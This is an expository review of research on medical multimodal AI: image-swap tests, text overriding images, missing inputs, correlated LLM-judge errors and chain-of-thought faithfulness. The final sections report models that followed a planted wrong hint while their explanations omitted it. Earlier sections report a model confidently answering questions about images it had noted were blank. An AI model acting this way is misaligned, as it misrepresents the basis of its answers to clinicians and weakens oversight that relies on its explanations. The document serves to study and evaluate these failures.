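Gemma's figures don't quite add up because it declined some questions. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered yes to every question. Mistral's model changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding changed. All eight systems fell into the same groups on a second set of radiographs, from Stanford.

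The four systems that use the image still kept roughly half of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap had made those answers wrong. This can happen even without text, since RAD-DINO receives none and kept 40.5% of its answers. A system can keep a wrong answer because it reads radiographs badly, and the swap test doesn't distinguish this from ignoring them.

The premium is closely related to balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on radiographs with the finding and on those without it. Qwen3-VL-32B's premium of 22.7 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61% on the replacement radiographs, close to its 62.3% on the originals. Balanced accuracy therefore provides much the same information if a test set has enough radiographs without the finding. The swap is more useful when nearly all the answers are yes. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present,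 MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% without receiving any radiographs. Across all 2,548 questions it scored 55.3%, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral's model. On questions that needed the radiograph, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B-text's.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that use the image, whereas blacking out a box of the same size in a far corner changed 3% to 10%. The marked region therefore matters for some answers. Only 6.3% of RAD-DINO's answers changed, although the image was its only input. Evidence outside the box may have been enough, and two radiologists judged that only 58 and 47 of the 120 boxes, respectively, covered the main location of the finding.

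Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had sharper images (512 pixels a side, compared with 224 for the systems), which might explain part of the gap. On another set of 80 cases, where the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because its output was "yes" for every case. This was higher than the scores of all three radiologists who read that set.

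The audit tested only open-weight models and gave them no text beyond the question. A decision-support system might also receive the radiologist's report, which can change how much the image contributes. In *ModaLens* (2026), adding the image raised balanced accuracy by 16.5 points when the model had no report, but lowered it by 5.3 points when it had one. The reference answers came from the reports, so the drop doesn't show that the image misled the model. Still, a model that uses the image when tested without a report may rely on it much less when it has one.

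### Are confident or firm answers more likely to come from the image?

A clinician normally gets one answer and can't compare it with the answer to another radiograph. Lotfinia and colleagues found no sign that answers based on the image were more confident, which would have helped to identify them. Among Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers, mean confidence was 82.3% for those that changed when the marked region was blacked out and 93.5% for those that didn't. The other systems that use the image showed the same pattern. This is probably because an answer near the dividing line between yes and no is easier to change. Mean confidence in wrong answers was also high, ranging from 80.7% to 98.0% depending on the system.

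A clinician could also challenge the answer and see whether the model keeps it. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, tested this in October using the same 60 Italian questions. A frontier vision-language model answered each question with the real image or a blank one. When the researchers then claimed that three specialists agreed on another option, the model abandoned 94.4% of the answers it had given with the real image and 98.1% of those it had given with a blank. When they only asked whether it was sure, it abandoned 62.5% of the answers given with the real image and 51.8% of those given with a blank. Answers given without the real image were therefore not measurably easier to overturn, and when the model was only asked whether it was sure, they were, if anything, slightly harder to overturn.

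The first comparison couldn't have shown much, because the model gave in so often that the two rates could differ by at most 5.6 points. A second model gave in less often, but its rates were also similar, at 34.2% with the real image and 36.8% with a blank one. The study is small, and only four of the 60 questions were ones the model consistently got right with the image and wrong without it. The study can't rule out a modest difference, but a clinician needs a clear difference to learn anything from a single answer.

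The model's own comments were not much help either. It noted that the image was blank in 35 of the 60 questions but still confidently answered 29 of those 35.

### Models released since mid-2026

Tests that remove or swap the image are hard to find for the newest general models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 and four other systems in September. Astra scored 86.0 on medical image understanding, compared with 81.5 for the best earlier reference model, but only 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, where a specialised model scored 57.1. All these tests included the images, so Astra's 86.0 could include questions it answered from the text alone.

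Locating something in an image is harder to do from text alone. Astra scored 73.9 at locating structures in three-dimensional scans, compared with 59.4 for the reference model. On two-dimensional images, it scored 61.5, compared with 81.8. These scores are good evidence that Astra can extract information from medical images, but weaker evidence that any particular diagnosis depends on the images, since a model could locate the pancreas correctly and still base its diagnosis on the notes.

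### What can be tested on one patient

Mirage scores, accuracy losses and the audit's three rates all require a test set with known answers. For a single patient whose diagnosis is unknown, one can still change the image and compare the outputs. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this kind of comparison, with and without the image, because one can't tell from the output alone whether an answer came from the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a coordinating program could run such checks before releasing an answer.

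The check can also target one phrase at a time. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the region that should match a phrase such as "small pleural effusion", disrupts it, asks the model again and compares the two answers. The method may pick the wrong region, and then an unchanged answer is little evidence that the model ignored the image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a simpler check, which blocks an answer if the image is blank or unrelated to the question. This is useful when an upload fails, but it doesn't show whether the model used a relevant image.

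For the woman with the suspected embolism, a tester could keep her notes unchanged, swap in radiographs from eight other patients, four with an effusion and four without, and ask each time whether the radiograph shows an effusion. If the system says yes to all eight, it is probably repeating the radiologist's report. If it is right about all eight, its answers almost certainly depend on the images, because random answers would all be right only once in 256 attempts. The answers could still depend on something that tends to accompany an effusion, such as a drain.

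The result might well be mixed. A system about as accurate as Qwen3-VL-32B in the audit, at 61% per radiograph, would get all eight right about 2% of the time, even if it used only the image. Repeating the test without the radiologist's report would help, since a system that says yes less often without it was probably relying on it. The tester should also repeat each question, because in the October study two identical runs with the real images differed on three of the 60 questions.

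These checks test only the effusion. If the diagnosis of embolism stayed the same, we could still conclude little about whether the system used the image, because her other symptoms point to a clot anyway.

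## What happens when the streams disagree or one is missing?

Lotfinia and colleagues gave their systems only a radiograph and a question. In a hospital, a radiograph also comes with a history, old notes and often a report, any of which can contradict it. When one does, the system has to choose which stream to follow, and it should tell the user about the conflict.

### When the text contradicts the radiograph

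*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest radiographs. Half were normal, and the other half showed exactly one of five conditions, such as an effusion or an enlarged heart. Each radiograph came with text about the patient, and the model had to say whether there was an abnormality, yes or no. The researchers then created conflicts by replacing either the text or the radiograph with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

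| Condition | Radiograph | Text | Correct answer follows | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | patient's own | patient's own | both | 83% | 83% |
| Text swapped | patient's own | opposite diagnosis | the radiograph | 18% | 17% |
| Radiograph swapped | opposite diagnosis | patient's own | the text | 82% | 82% |
| Text alone | none | patient's own | the text | 83% | 83% |
| Radiograph alone | patient's own | none | the radiograph | 67% | 68% |

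GPT-5's answers matched the text in 82% of cases, both when the answer key followed the radiograph and when it followed the text. Because there are only two possible answers, it scored 18% in the first condition and 82% in the second. The falls from 83% to 18% and from 83% to 82% are therefore the same result. A model that made no use of the radiograph would perform exactly as it does with the text alone, scoring 17% and 83%. GPT-5 came within one percentage point of both scores.

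The other models also favored the text over the image, scoring between 17% and 34% when the text was swapped. Adding an instruction to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. Restrepo and colleagues also report that the swapped text overturned 62% of GPT-5's correct answers, but that figure is probably too low, because a fall in accuracy from 83% to 18% means at least 78% of them were overturned.

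How worrying this is depends partly on what the text contained. Restrepo and colleagues call it a clinical history in some places and a report in others. A history gives the reason for the X-ray, such as breathlessness, whereas a report states what the radiologist found. A full report would have given the models the answer, because a program extracted the labels in this collection from the reports. But with full reports, GPT-5 would probably have scored well above 83% on the text alone. In *CheXFuse*, Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on radiographs and the findings sections of reports. It reached 95.7% on a similar question, and 95.6% after they had masked many of the diagnostic words. The text in the conflict experiment therefore probably contained less than a full report, though it still revealed more about the answer than GPT-5 could get from the radiograph.

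Misleading text can also override the image, even when the lesion is outlined. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, asked FundusExpert-1B, a small model for photographs of the retina, to choose between bleeding and drusen (yellow deposits). With the lesion outlined, it was right in 75% of 100 cases. When they added a sentence suggesting the other finding, it was right in 46%. When they also asked it to describe the lesions step by step before answering, it was right in 36%. This result comes from one small model and one data set, but it is a reason to doubt that asking for more reasoning will fix the problem.

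### Is following the text a mistake?

When Restrepo and colleagues swap the text, they score the model's answer against the radiograph, because they consider the image the primary evidence and the report an interpretation of it. This is a reasonable way to test what a model relies on, but a poor rule for deciding which input a system should follow. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the radiograph. If both come from the same patient and the errors are independent, the text is right and the image reading wrong in 0.83 × 0.33, or about 27% of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.17 × 0.67, or about 11%. The text is then right in about 71% of disagreements, so GPT-5 should usually follow it. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 scored 50% on the radiograph alone, which is chance, so ignoring it would not lower their accuracy.

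This argument assumes that the text is about today's radiograph. In the experiment, the text belonged to another patient, which also happens in hospitals when someone misfiles a report. Outdated notes are probably more common than misfiled ones. If last year's report on the woman with the suspected embolism says "lungs clear" and today's film shows an effusion, both can be right, and a system that follows the text will miss the effusion. But if a radiologist has just reported today's film, her report is probably better evidence than the model's own reading. In Lotfinia and colleagues' audit, both radiologists who read the balanced set did better than every system.

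A system therefore needs information on who wrote the text, when, and about which image. Even when the report is good, a system that follows it can't serve as a check on it, so a clinician who wants a second reading of the film would get the first one reworded.

### Do models report the conflict?

Choosing the wrong stream and failing to report a conflict are separate faults. Restrepo and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, so a model that detected a conflict could not report it.

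In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) showed four models radiographs paired with reports and asked whether each image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model answered "contradicts" for any mismatched pair. Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99% of them, while the smaller of two LLaVA models mostly gave answers in an unusable format.

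The models may detect the conflict but still avoid contradicting the report. Eldagla and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. Given one matched and one mismatched pair, the classifier identified the mismatched one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Amplifying this signal inside one model, InternVL2-8B, made it hedge more often but never made it answer "contradicts". They conclude that the models are uncertain rather than withholding a conflict they have detected. That seems right, but the signal is so weak that the models may read radiographs too poorly to detect most mismatches.

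All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Larger models of the same period did somewhat better in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), where Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of images that didn't match the clinical text and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. These rates are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 perform. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), an earlier paper by Restrepo's group, found that text dominance came with systematic overconfidence, which makes low detection rates more serious.

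### Old reports that don't bear on the question

In a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues kept the current text and radiograph consistent and added up to five earlier reports, written by GPT-5 and dated three to 12 months before. The reports covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray. They were all normal if the current radiograph was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal.

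The weaker models got worse as the reports accumulated. LLaVA 1.5 fell from 79% to 66% and Janus-Pro from 70% to as low as 53%. Medical training didn't reliably help, since MedGemma fell only from 84% to 80% but its successor, MedGemma 1.5, fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%.

The test is harsher than most real records, where old reports aren't all misleading. The previous chest X-ray is also relevant, because radiologists routinely compare a new film with the last one. For the frontier models, the result is reassuring but narrow. They could stay accurate by following the current text and ignoring the older text, so the experiment shows only that they can tell new text from old when both are clearly dated. It didn't test notes copied forward from last year, which carry today's date.

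Restrepo and colleagues also asked each question in four wordings and measured how well each model's answers agreed across them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 scored 0.75 in the conflict experiment and 0.95 in the history experiment, while Janus-Pro scored 0.05 and 0.24. The only frontier models in the study were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025.

### The same finding as an image and as a sentence

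Models may follow text partly because they extract more information from it than from images. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 452 difficult published cases with an average of about eight images each, including scans, microscope slides and laboratory tables. Eighteen models received the history with either the raw images or experts' written findings from those images, and had to choose the final diagnosis from a list of close alternatives.

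On the 398 English cases, GPT-5.2 was right 60.5% of the time with the images and 75.1% with the written findings. OpenAI's o3 went from 64.1% to 75.4%, and the open models that were tested both ways gained 14 to 19 percentage points. Two senior physicians averaged 72.1%. The best model with raw images, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 64.6%. Some of the gain may come from conclusions the experts included in their written findings, but most of it is probably because the models read the images poorly.

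Chen and colleagues then measured how much each piece of evidence mattered by removing it, such as the CT scan, and calculating how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers shifted. They did this once with the evidence as an image and once as text. If a model used both forms equally well, the two shifts would be about the same. In the three small models they tested, evidence that shifted the probabilities in one form often hardly shifted them in the other, and microscope slides usually had less effect as images than as text.

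Removing the history and examination findings made these small models slightly more accurate. Lingshu rose from 36.9% to 44.0% and HuatuoGPT-Vision from 38.7% to 42.2%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only half a point, or two cases. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely too much on text. The test design may also contribute, because the wrong options were diagnoses that GPT-5 had listed as plausible for the case, so the history often fits several of them. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that a system does better without the history. An instruction to pay attention to microscope slides raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

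A good history can also hide poor image reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on low back pain in November 2025. Specialists judged 88.4% of the recommendations in the chatbots' text answers accurate. The chatbots averaged 1.70 on a 1-to-4 scale for three scan-only cases. They averaged 3.35 on a 1-to-5 scale for two cases where the history and the scans disagreed.

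One of those two patients had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and a positive blood test for HLA-B27, a gene variant that most people with the disease carry. The chatbots generally found this diagnosis but missed secondary ones that required the scans. Zhang and colleagues infer that the chatbots were diagnosing from the text. This is plausible, but they didn't run the cases without the scans, and two cases can't establish a pattern. A positive HLA-B27 test is also a good reason to suspect the disease. It may be more worrying that the chatbots included a disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor, in 82.8% of their text answers but in only 14 of their 50 answers about images, even though the image answers were worse.

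### When a radiograph changes the reading of a photograph

Two images can also conflict. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, all current in autumn 2026. They paired each of 40 real chest radiographs with two synthetic photographs of the same imaginary person. One photograph showed a sign of the disease that the radiograph suggested, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox beside a film that could show chickenpox pneumonia. The other showed a harmless lookalike, such as acne. The models had to describe each image separately and then suggest what the findings might mean.

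For the harmless photographs, the researchers counted how often a model described a significant abnormality that wasn't there:

| Model | Photograph alone | With the radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |

The increase was statistically significant for Astra and Fable but not for Gemini. The invented findings tended to fit the radiograph. When Astra had only a photograph of painted nails, it noted the pale-yellow polish. When it also had a radiograph showing fluid around both lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, which would suggest yellow nail syndrome, a rare disease that can cause such fluid.

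The same tendency helped when the photograph did show the disease, cutting Astra's error rate from 15% without the radiograph to 2.5% with it. Across all 80 photographs, the number of errors barely changed, from 22 to 24, but more of them were now in cases where the two images didn't belong together. Those errors are harder for a clinician to catch because the two descriptions now agree, and the agreement can be mistaken for independent evidence when both descriptions rely on the radiograph.

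Banerjee and colleagues chose harmless findings that resemble signs of disease, so real error rates should be lower. They also used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to grade the descriptions and didn't check its grades against clinicians' grades. Still, acne and pneumonia can occur in the same person, and a good system would have reported both without connecting them.

### When an input is missing or has failed

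An input can be missing because nobody ordered the test, because the result isn't back, or because an upload failed. The system should show which of these happened, since the user may need to order the test, wait for the result or send the file again. It should also show which of its conclusions depend on the missing input, and it should never treat a missing result as a normal one.

Developers have mostly worked on keeping the model accurate when data is missing. *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026) reviews several approaches, including hiding inputs at random during training so that the model learns to work without them. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities*, estimate how reliable each available stream is and give the more reliable ones more weight. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer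 Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) reports an experiment on lung and kidney cancer that filled gaps in the data with a placeholder value. Adding scans and gene activity to the clinical data gave small and inconsistent gains, but these streams partly made up for the loss when the researchers removed the cancer's stage from the inputs.

*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care* (2026) describes a model that generates a substitute for a missing stream. If an intensive-care patient has notes but no measurements, the model uses the notes to generate an internal substitute for the measurements. This may improve predictions, but the substitute can't contain anything about the patient that wasn't already in the notes, so a clinician would be wrong to believe that the system used both notes and measurements.

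Models don't necessarily become more cautious when they know less. When *IMCBench* (2026) removed the patient's record from simulated conversations about skin problems, the models' advice became less safe, but their scores for handling uncertainty changed by only 0.01.

### Flag, doubt, refuse or test again?

The most direct remedy is a program that compares the streams and flags any conflict. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes one such program, called RAD-LINTER. An image classifier scores the radiograph for nine findings, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. A high score for effusion beside a report of "no effusion" produces a flag. The classifier never receives the report, so the text can't influence its scores.

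Cheng and colleagues tested RAD-LINTER on groups of four pairs, each pair made up of a report and a set of scores. Each group combined two reports, one stating a finding and one not, with two sets of scores, one high and one low for that finding. Two of the four pairs conflicted, so a checker that read only the report or only the scores would get half of them right. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of 524 pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-based program. On a second set, which included reports that were harder to label, RAD-LINTER classified 93.4% correctly and the keyword-based program 75.3%.

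Half of the test pairs conflicted, but few would in a hospital. If 20 of 1,000 reports conflict with the scores, and RAD-LINTER is correct for 93.4% of both the conflicting and the consistent reports, it will flag about 19 of the 20 conflicting reports and wrongly flag about 65 of the 980 consistent ones. Even a correct flag shows only that the classifier and the report disagree, so a clinician still has to find out which is wrong.

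Another remedy is to lower the system's confidence where the streams disagree. *EnTrust* (Mahapatra, Das and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that outline tumours and other structures using several scans of the same body part. Its model separates what the scans agree on from where they conflict, generates five possible outlines that differ most in the areas of conflict, and marks those areas as uncertain. For brain tumours, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 6.1 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the best competing method, and the improvement was similar on three other data sets. But a scan can't be lined up point by point with a doctor's note, as it can with another scan. Mahapatra and colleagues also haven't tested whether the uncertainty maps help clinicians, who already expect the edge of a tumour to be uncertain.

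A system can also refuse to answer or ask for a new test. Refusal is safest when the answer depends on the missing or disputed input, but in an emergency it can leave the doctor without advice. A new test may resolve the uncertainty, though it takes time and can carry risks. For the woman with the suspected embolism, the right choice depends on how the conflict would affect her diagnosis or treatment.

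Suppose the radiologist reports a small effusion and an independent image model finds none. The system should first check that the report belongs to today's radiograph. If it does, the system should show both readings with their sources and lower its confidence in the effusion. It doesn't need to refuse to answer or request a repeat radiograph, because the effusion doesn't affect her Wells score and the CT scan would show it anyway.

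If her radiograph fails to upload, the system should refuse to describe it. It can still raise the possibility of embolism based on her calf symptoms and breathlessness. It can also pass on the radiologist's finding, as long as it attributes the finding to the report and doesn't claim to have examined the radiograph.

A conflict about her kidneys is more serious. Suppose a recent note says "normal kidney function" but this morning's result gives a creatinine clearance of 22 mL/min. The system should use the result, flag the note and suggest repeating the blood test if anyone doubts the result. The doctor needs to know about the conflict before choosing a scan with contrast dye. The conflict is less urgent for enoxaparin dosing. If her doctors decide to treat her despite the recent bleed, the first injection is 70 mg on either schedule, and the schedules don't differ until 12 hours later,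 when only one calls for a second injection. The system could therefore recommend the first dose and wait for the repeat result before recommending an interval.

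## Why can every part pass its check and the conclusion still be wrong?

Suppose the streams agree, every upload has worked, and the system has corrected the enoxaparin dose for the woman with the suspected embolism. It now supports its plan with six statements. Her right calf is swollen and tender. She took a long flight two days ago. Her radiograph shows a small pleural effusion. Her creatinine clearance is 22 mL/min. The 2026 embolism guideline recommends low-molecular-weight heparin over unfractionated heparin. The enoxaparin label gives 1 mg/kg once a day for her kidney function, which comes to 70 mg. The system concludes that she probably has an embolism and should get her first injection now, before the scan.

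All six statements pass their checks, but the conclusion may still be wrong. The statements about the calf, the flight and the clearance match the record, a radiologist can see the effusion on the film, and the guideline and the label contain what the system cites.

The six statements alone don't establish how strongly they suggest a clot. Her failing kidneys could explain the effusion and the breathlessness, and a torn muscle could explain the calf finding. The system had to weigh these explanations against an embolism and may have done it badly, for example by counting the calf finding once for every document that mentions it.

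The system also left out her recent stomach bleed, and a record check doesn't detect omissions.

Finally, the guideline passage is real, but it covers which drug to choose once a doctor has decided to treat, not whether to treat. The passage discussed earlier, on treatment before a delayed scan, applies only when the bleeding risk is low.

If we add the bleed to the list, the six statements are as well supported as before, but the plan to inject before the scan no longer follows. Checking the six statements more carefully therefore could not have justified the plan. The plan also depends on claims that no other explanation fits better, that nothing relevant is missing, and that the cited recommendation covers this decision. A developer could make the system state these claims and send them to the checker too, but each is a claim about everything known about the patient, so checking it means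 more or less working up the case again.

### Twelve links and a million combinations

Suppose a plan depends on twelve steps, such as reading the effusion, finding the newest kidney result, choosing the current guideline and calculating the dose. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all twelve are right about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). For all twelve to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

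This isn't an estimate of how often real systems are wrong. Errors tend to occur together in difficult cases, which leaves more of the other cases error-free. Some links also matter little. Her flight adds nothing to her Wells score, so a mistake about its date might not change anything.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much checking helps. If a check catches and corrects nine in ten errors on every link, the chance that every link is right rises from 54% to 94%. If the check covers only ten links, leaving the weighing of the evidence and the choice of recommendation at 95% each, the chance is 86%, and most of the remaining failures come from those two unchecked links.

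Testing the system in advance can't cover those two links either. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways, so a test set of 1,000 patients would include fewer than one in a thousand of them. Developers don't need to test them all, since many never occur and most findings don't change the meaning of most others. The 20 findings give only 760 combinations of two results, and many of these can occur in the same patient. There are 9,120 combinations of three results. But the woman's plan depends on at least three facts together (the suspected clot, the kidneys and the bleed), and real findings also have sizes and dates.

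### How often are the findings right and the diagnosis wrong?

*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MedThinkVQA, a benchmark that helps separate errors in the parts from errors in combining them. It has 8,067 radiology teaching cases, 720 of them for testing, averaging 6.62 images each. The model gets a short history and the images and chooses among five diagnoses. The researchers removed many cases that text-only models could solve. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 57.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 55.3% and GPT-5.2 at 54.9%.

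According to the abstract, over 70% of the errors in the models' explanations come from reading the images and integrating evidence across them, but the evidence for this figure is weaker than it sounds. Two medical experts examined 202 steps from 50 cases, found errors in 44, and attributed 34 of these (77%) to misunderstanding an image. With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be between about 63% and 87%. GPT-5, which judged a much larger set, gave this label to 64% of 1,509 faulty steps and to 69% of the 182 faulty steps that were critical to the diagnosis. There was no separate label for errors in integrating images, which matters because a model that reads each image correctly and then combines them badly would pass a check on every image.

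Still, most of these errors seem to be in the parts, so better checks on the parts would probably prevent many wrong diagnoses. Yao and colleagues also gave four models a radiologist's written summary of the images, which raised accuracy by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points. The reported gains imply an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-5 and 76% for MedGemma-27B. Even with an expert's imaging findings, these models chose the wrong diagnosis in roughly 12% to 24% of cases. The true error rate may be higher, because a radiologist who knows the diagnosis may write a summary that points towards it.

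### The same facts and a different plan

If the checked facts determined the plan, a system given the same facts twice would propose the same plan twice. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, using 107 cases of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer from one hospital in South Korea. They gave each model each case's written summary four times, in a new session each time with memory turned off. The models had to choose surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance or further tests.

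| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | First answer agreed with the board | Most frequent answer agreed with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

Of the four models, GPT-4o agreed with the tumour board most often when judged by first answers, and Gemini 3 Pro did when judged by most frequent answers. Neither result is impressive, because a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with the board on 77 of the 107 patients (72.0%). Some of the changes between runs may be smaller than they look. Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment, so "surgery, then chemotherapy" and "chemotherapy, then surgery" count as different plans.

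A check on the facts would still have given the same result for all four runs, because the input was identical. Krollmann and colleagues' three runs per case, described earlier, also often disagreed. A developer can reduce this variation by fixing the random element in how the model picks its words. But then the user gets the same plan every time without finding out that others were possible, and that plan may still be wrong.

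In the four cases that Jo and colleagues reviewed in detail, the explanations read fluently whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so they didn't help to tell good plans from bad ones. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the newer models released since.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An LLM judge could in principle assess the conclusion as well as the parts. How much this adds depends on whether the judge's errors are independent of the model's. If the model is wrong in 5% of its statements and the judge misses one error in ten, one statement in 200 is wrong but approved. But if both learned the same misconception from the same text, the judge might miss half of the errors, and one statement in 40 would be wrong but approved.

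*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this overlap for nine LLM judges on a general, non-medical task. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

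Researchers disagree on whether using models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Even a different type of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLMs with cheaper models built for judging, and the LLMs repeated nearly all of one of these models' confident errors.

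None of these five studies of overlap is about medicine, but the cancer study allows a rough comparison. If the four models had departed from the board's decision independently, all four would have done so in one or two of the 107 cases, but they did so in 17. Some of the excess is because certain cases are hard for everyone, and in some of the 17 the board may have been wrong. Whatever the reason, a doctor who saw all four models disagree with the board would have had much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would provide.

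Model judges can be good at narrower tasks. When GPT-5 judged the MedThinkVQA steps, its chance-corrected agreement with the two experts was 0.84 and 0.70, compared with 0.82 between the experts.

### Can the stated reasoning close the gap?

Most current models can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought were a faithful explanation of the answer, a clinician could read it to see how the model had weighed the evidence and what it had ignored.

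*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, with an added line claiming that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it anyway. A referral marked "?PE" is a similar hint, and a clinician reading the explanation might never learn how much it had influenced the diagnosis.

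When the cue was subtler, with option B correct in every example question, the models showed no tendency to choose B afterwards. *MedOmni-45°* (2025), an earlier medical benchmark, used seven kinds of misleading hint. According to Afolabi and colleagues' summary of it, no model combined safety and performance well.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation is incomplete. In their non-medical tests, models with larger computing budgets mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a fair objection to calling the explanations false, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use them for verification, because an explanation that omits the decisive input can't reveal that the input was wrong.

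Other researchers delete the facts that a model cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the passage of the question behind each reasoning step, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. They nevertheless conclude that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, because they compare a rate among the 8 to 14 questions each model had got wrong with a rate among the 86 to 92 it had got right.

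Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly small models with 150 questions. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, but rewording the question without deleting anything changed it about 22% of the time, averaged over the models. The test therefore hardly distinguishes a missing fact from a change of wording. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap may mostly reflect how the models phrased the concepts, rather than different reasons for the same answer, because a single model asked the same question repeatedly shared only about 3% to 14% of its own concepts between runs.

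Low rates in these tests don't prove that the explanations are unfaithful. If a tester deleted the flight from the woman's notes, a good doctor would still suspect an embolism, and we wouldn't conclude that the doctor had lied about considering the flight. A test that records only whether the final answer changed will miss facts that shifted the probability, but not enough to change the answer.

Some experiments found that a model's stated reasoning is connected to its answer. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning about a scan, such as "left" to "right", and let the model finish from there. When the edit should have changed the answer, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma's in 61.6%. Both models followed left-right changes least often. *TRIAGE* (2026) tests a system that predicts patients'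 risk. Erasing the measurements that the explanation cited changed the predictions for 1,000 patients much more than erasing the same number at random. So explanations can contain information about what the prediction depends on, at least in a system designed for it.

Models are less good at identifying what would change their answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models for a minimal change to each case that would alter the answer, and only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. The most common failure was a change that left the answer the same. Training may add to the problem. *EarlyDx* (2026), a data set of emergency diagnoses, includes optional explanations that a model wrote after receiving the correct diagnoses, and describes them as post-hoc. A system trained on them could learn to write good reasons for an answer it had reached in some other way.

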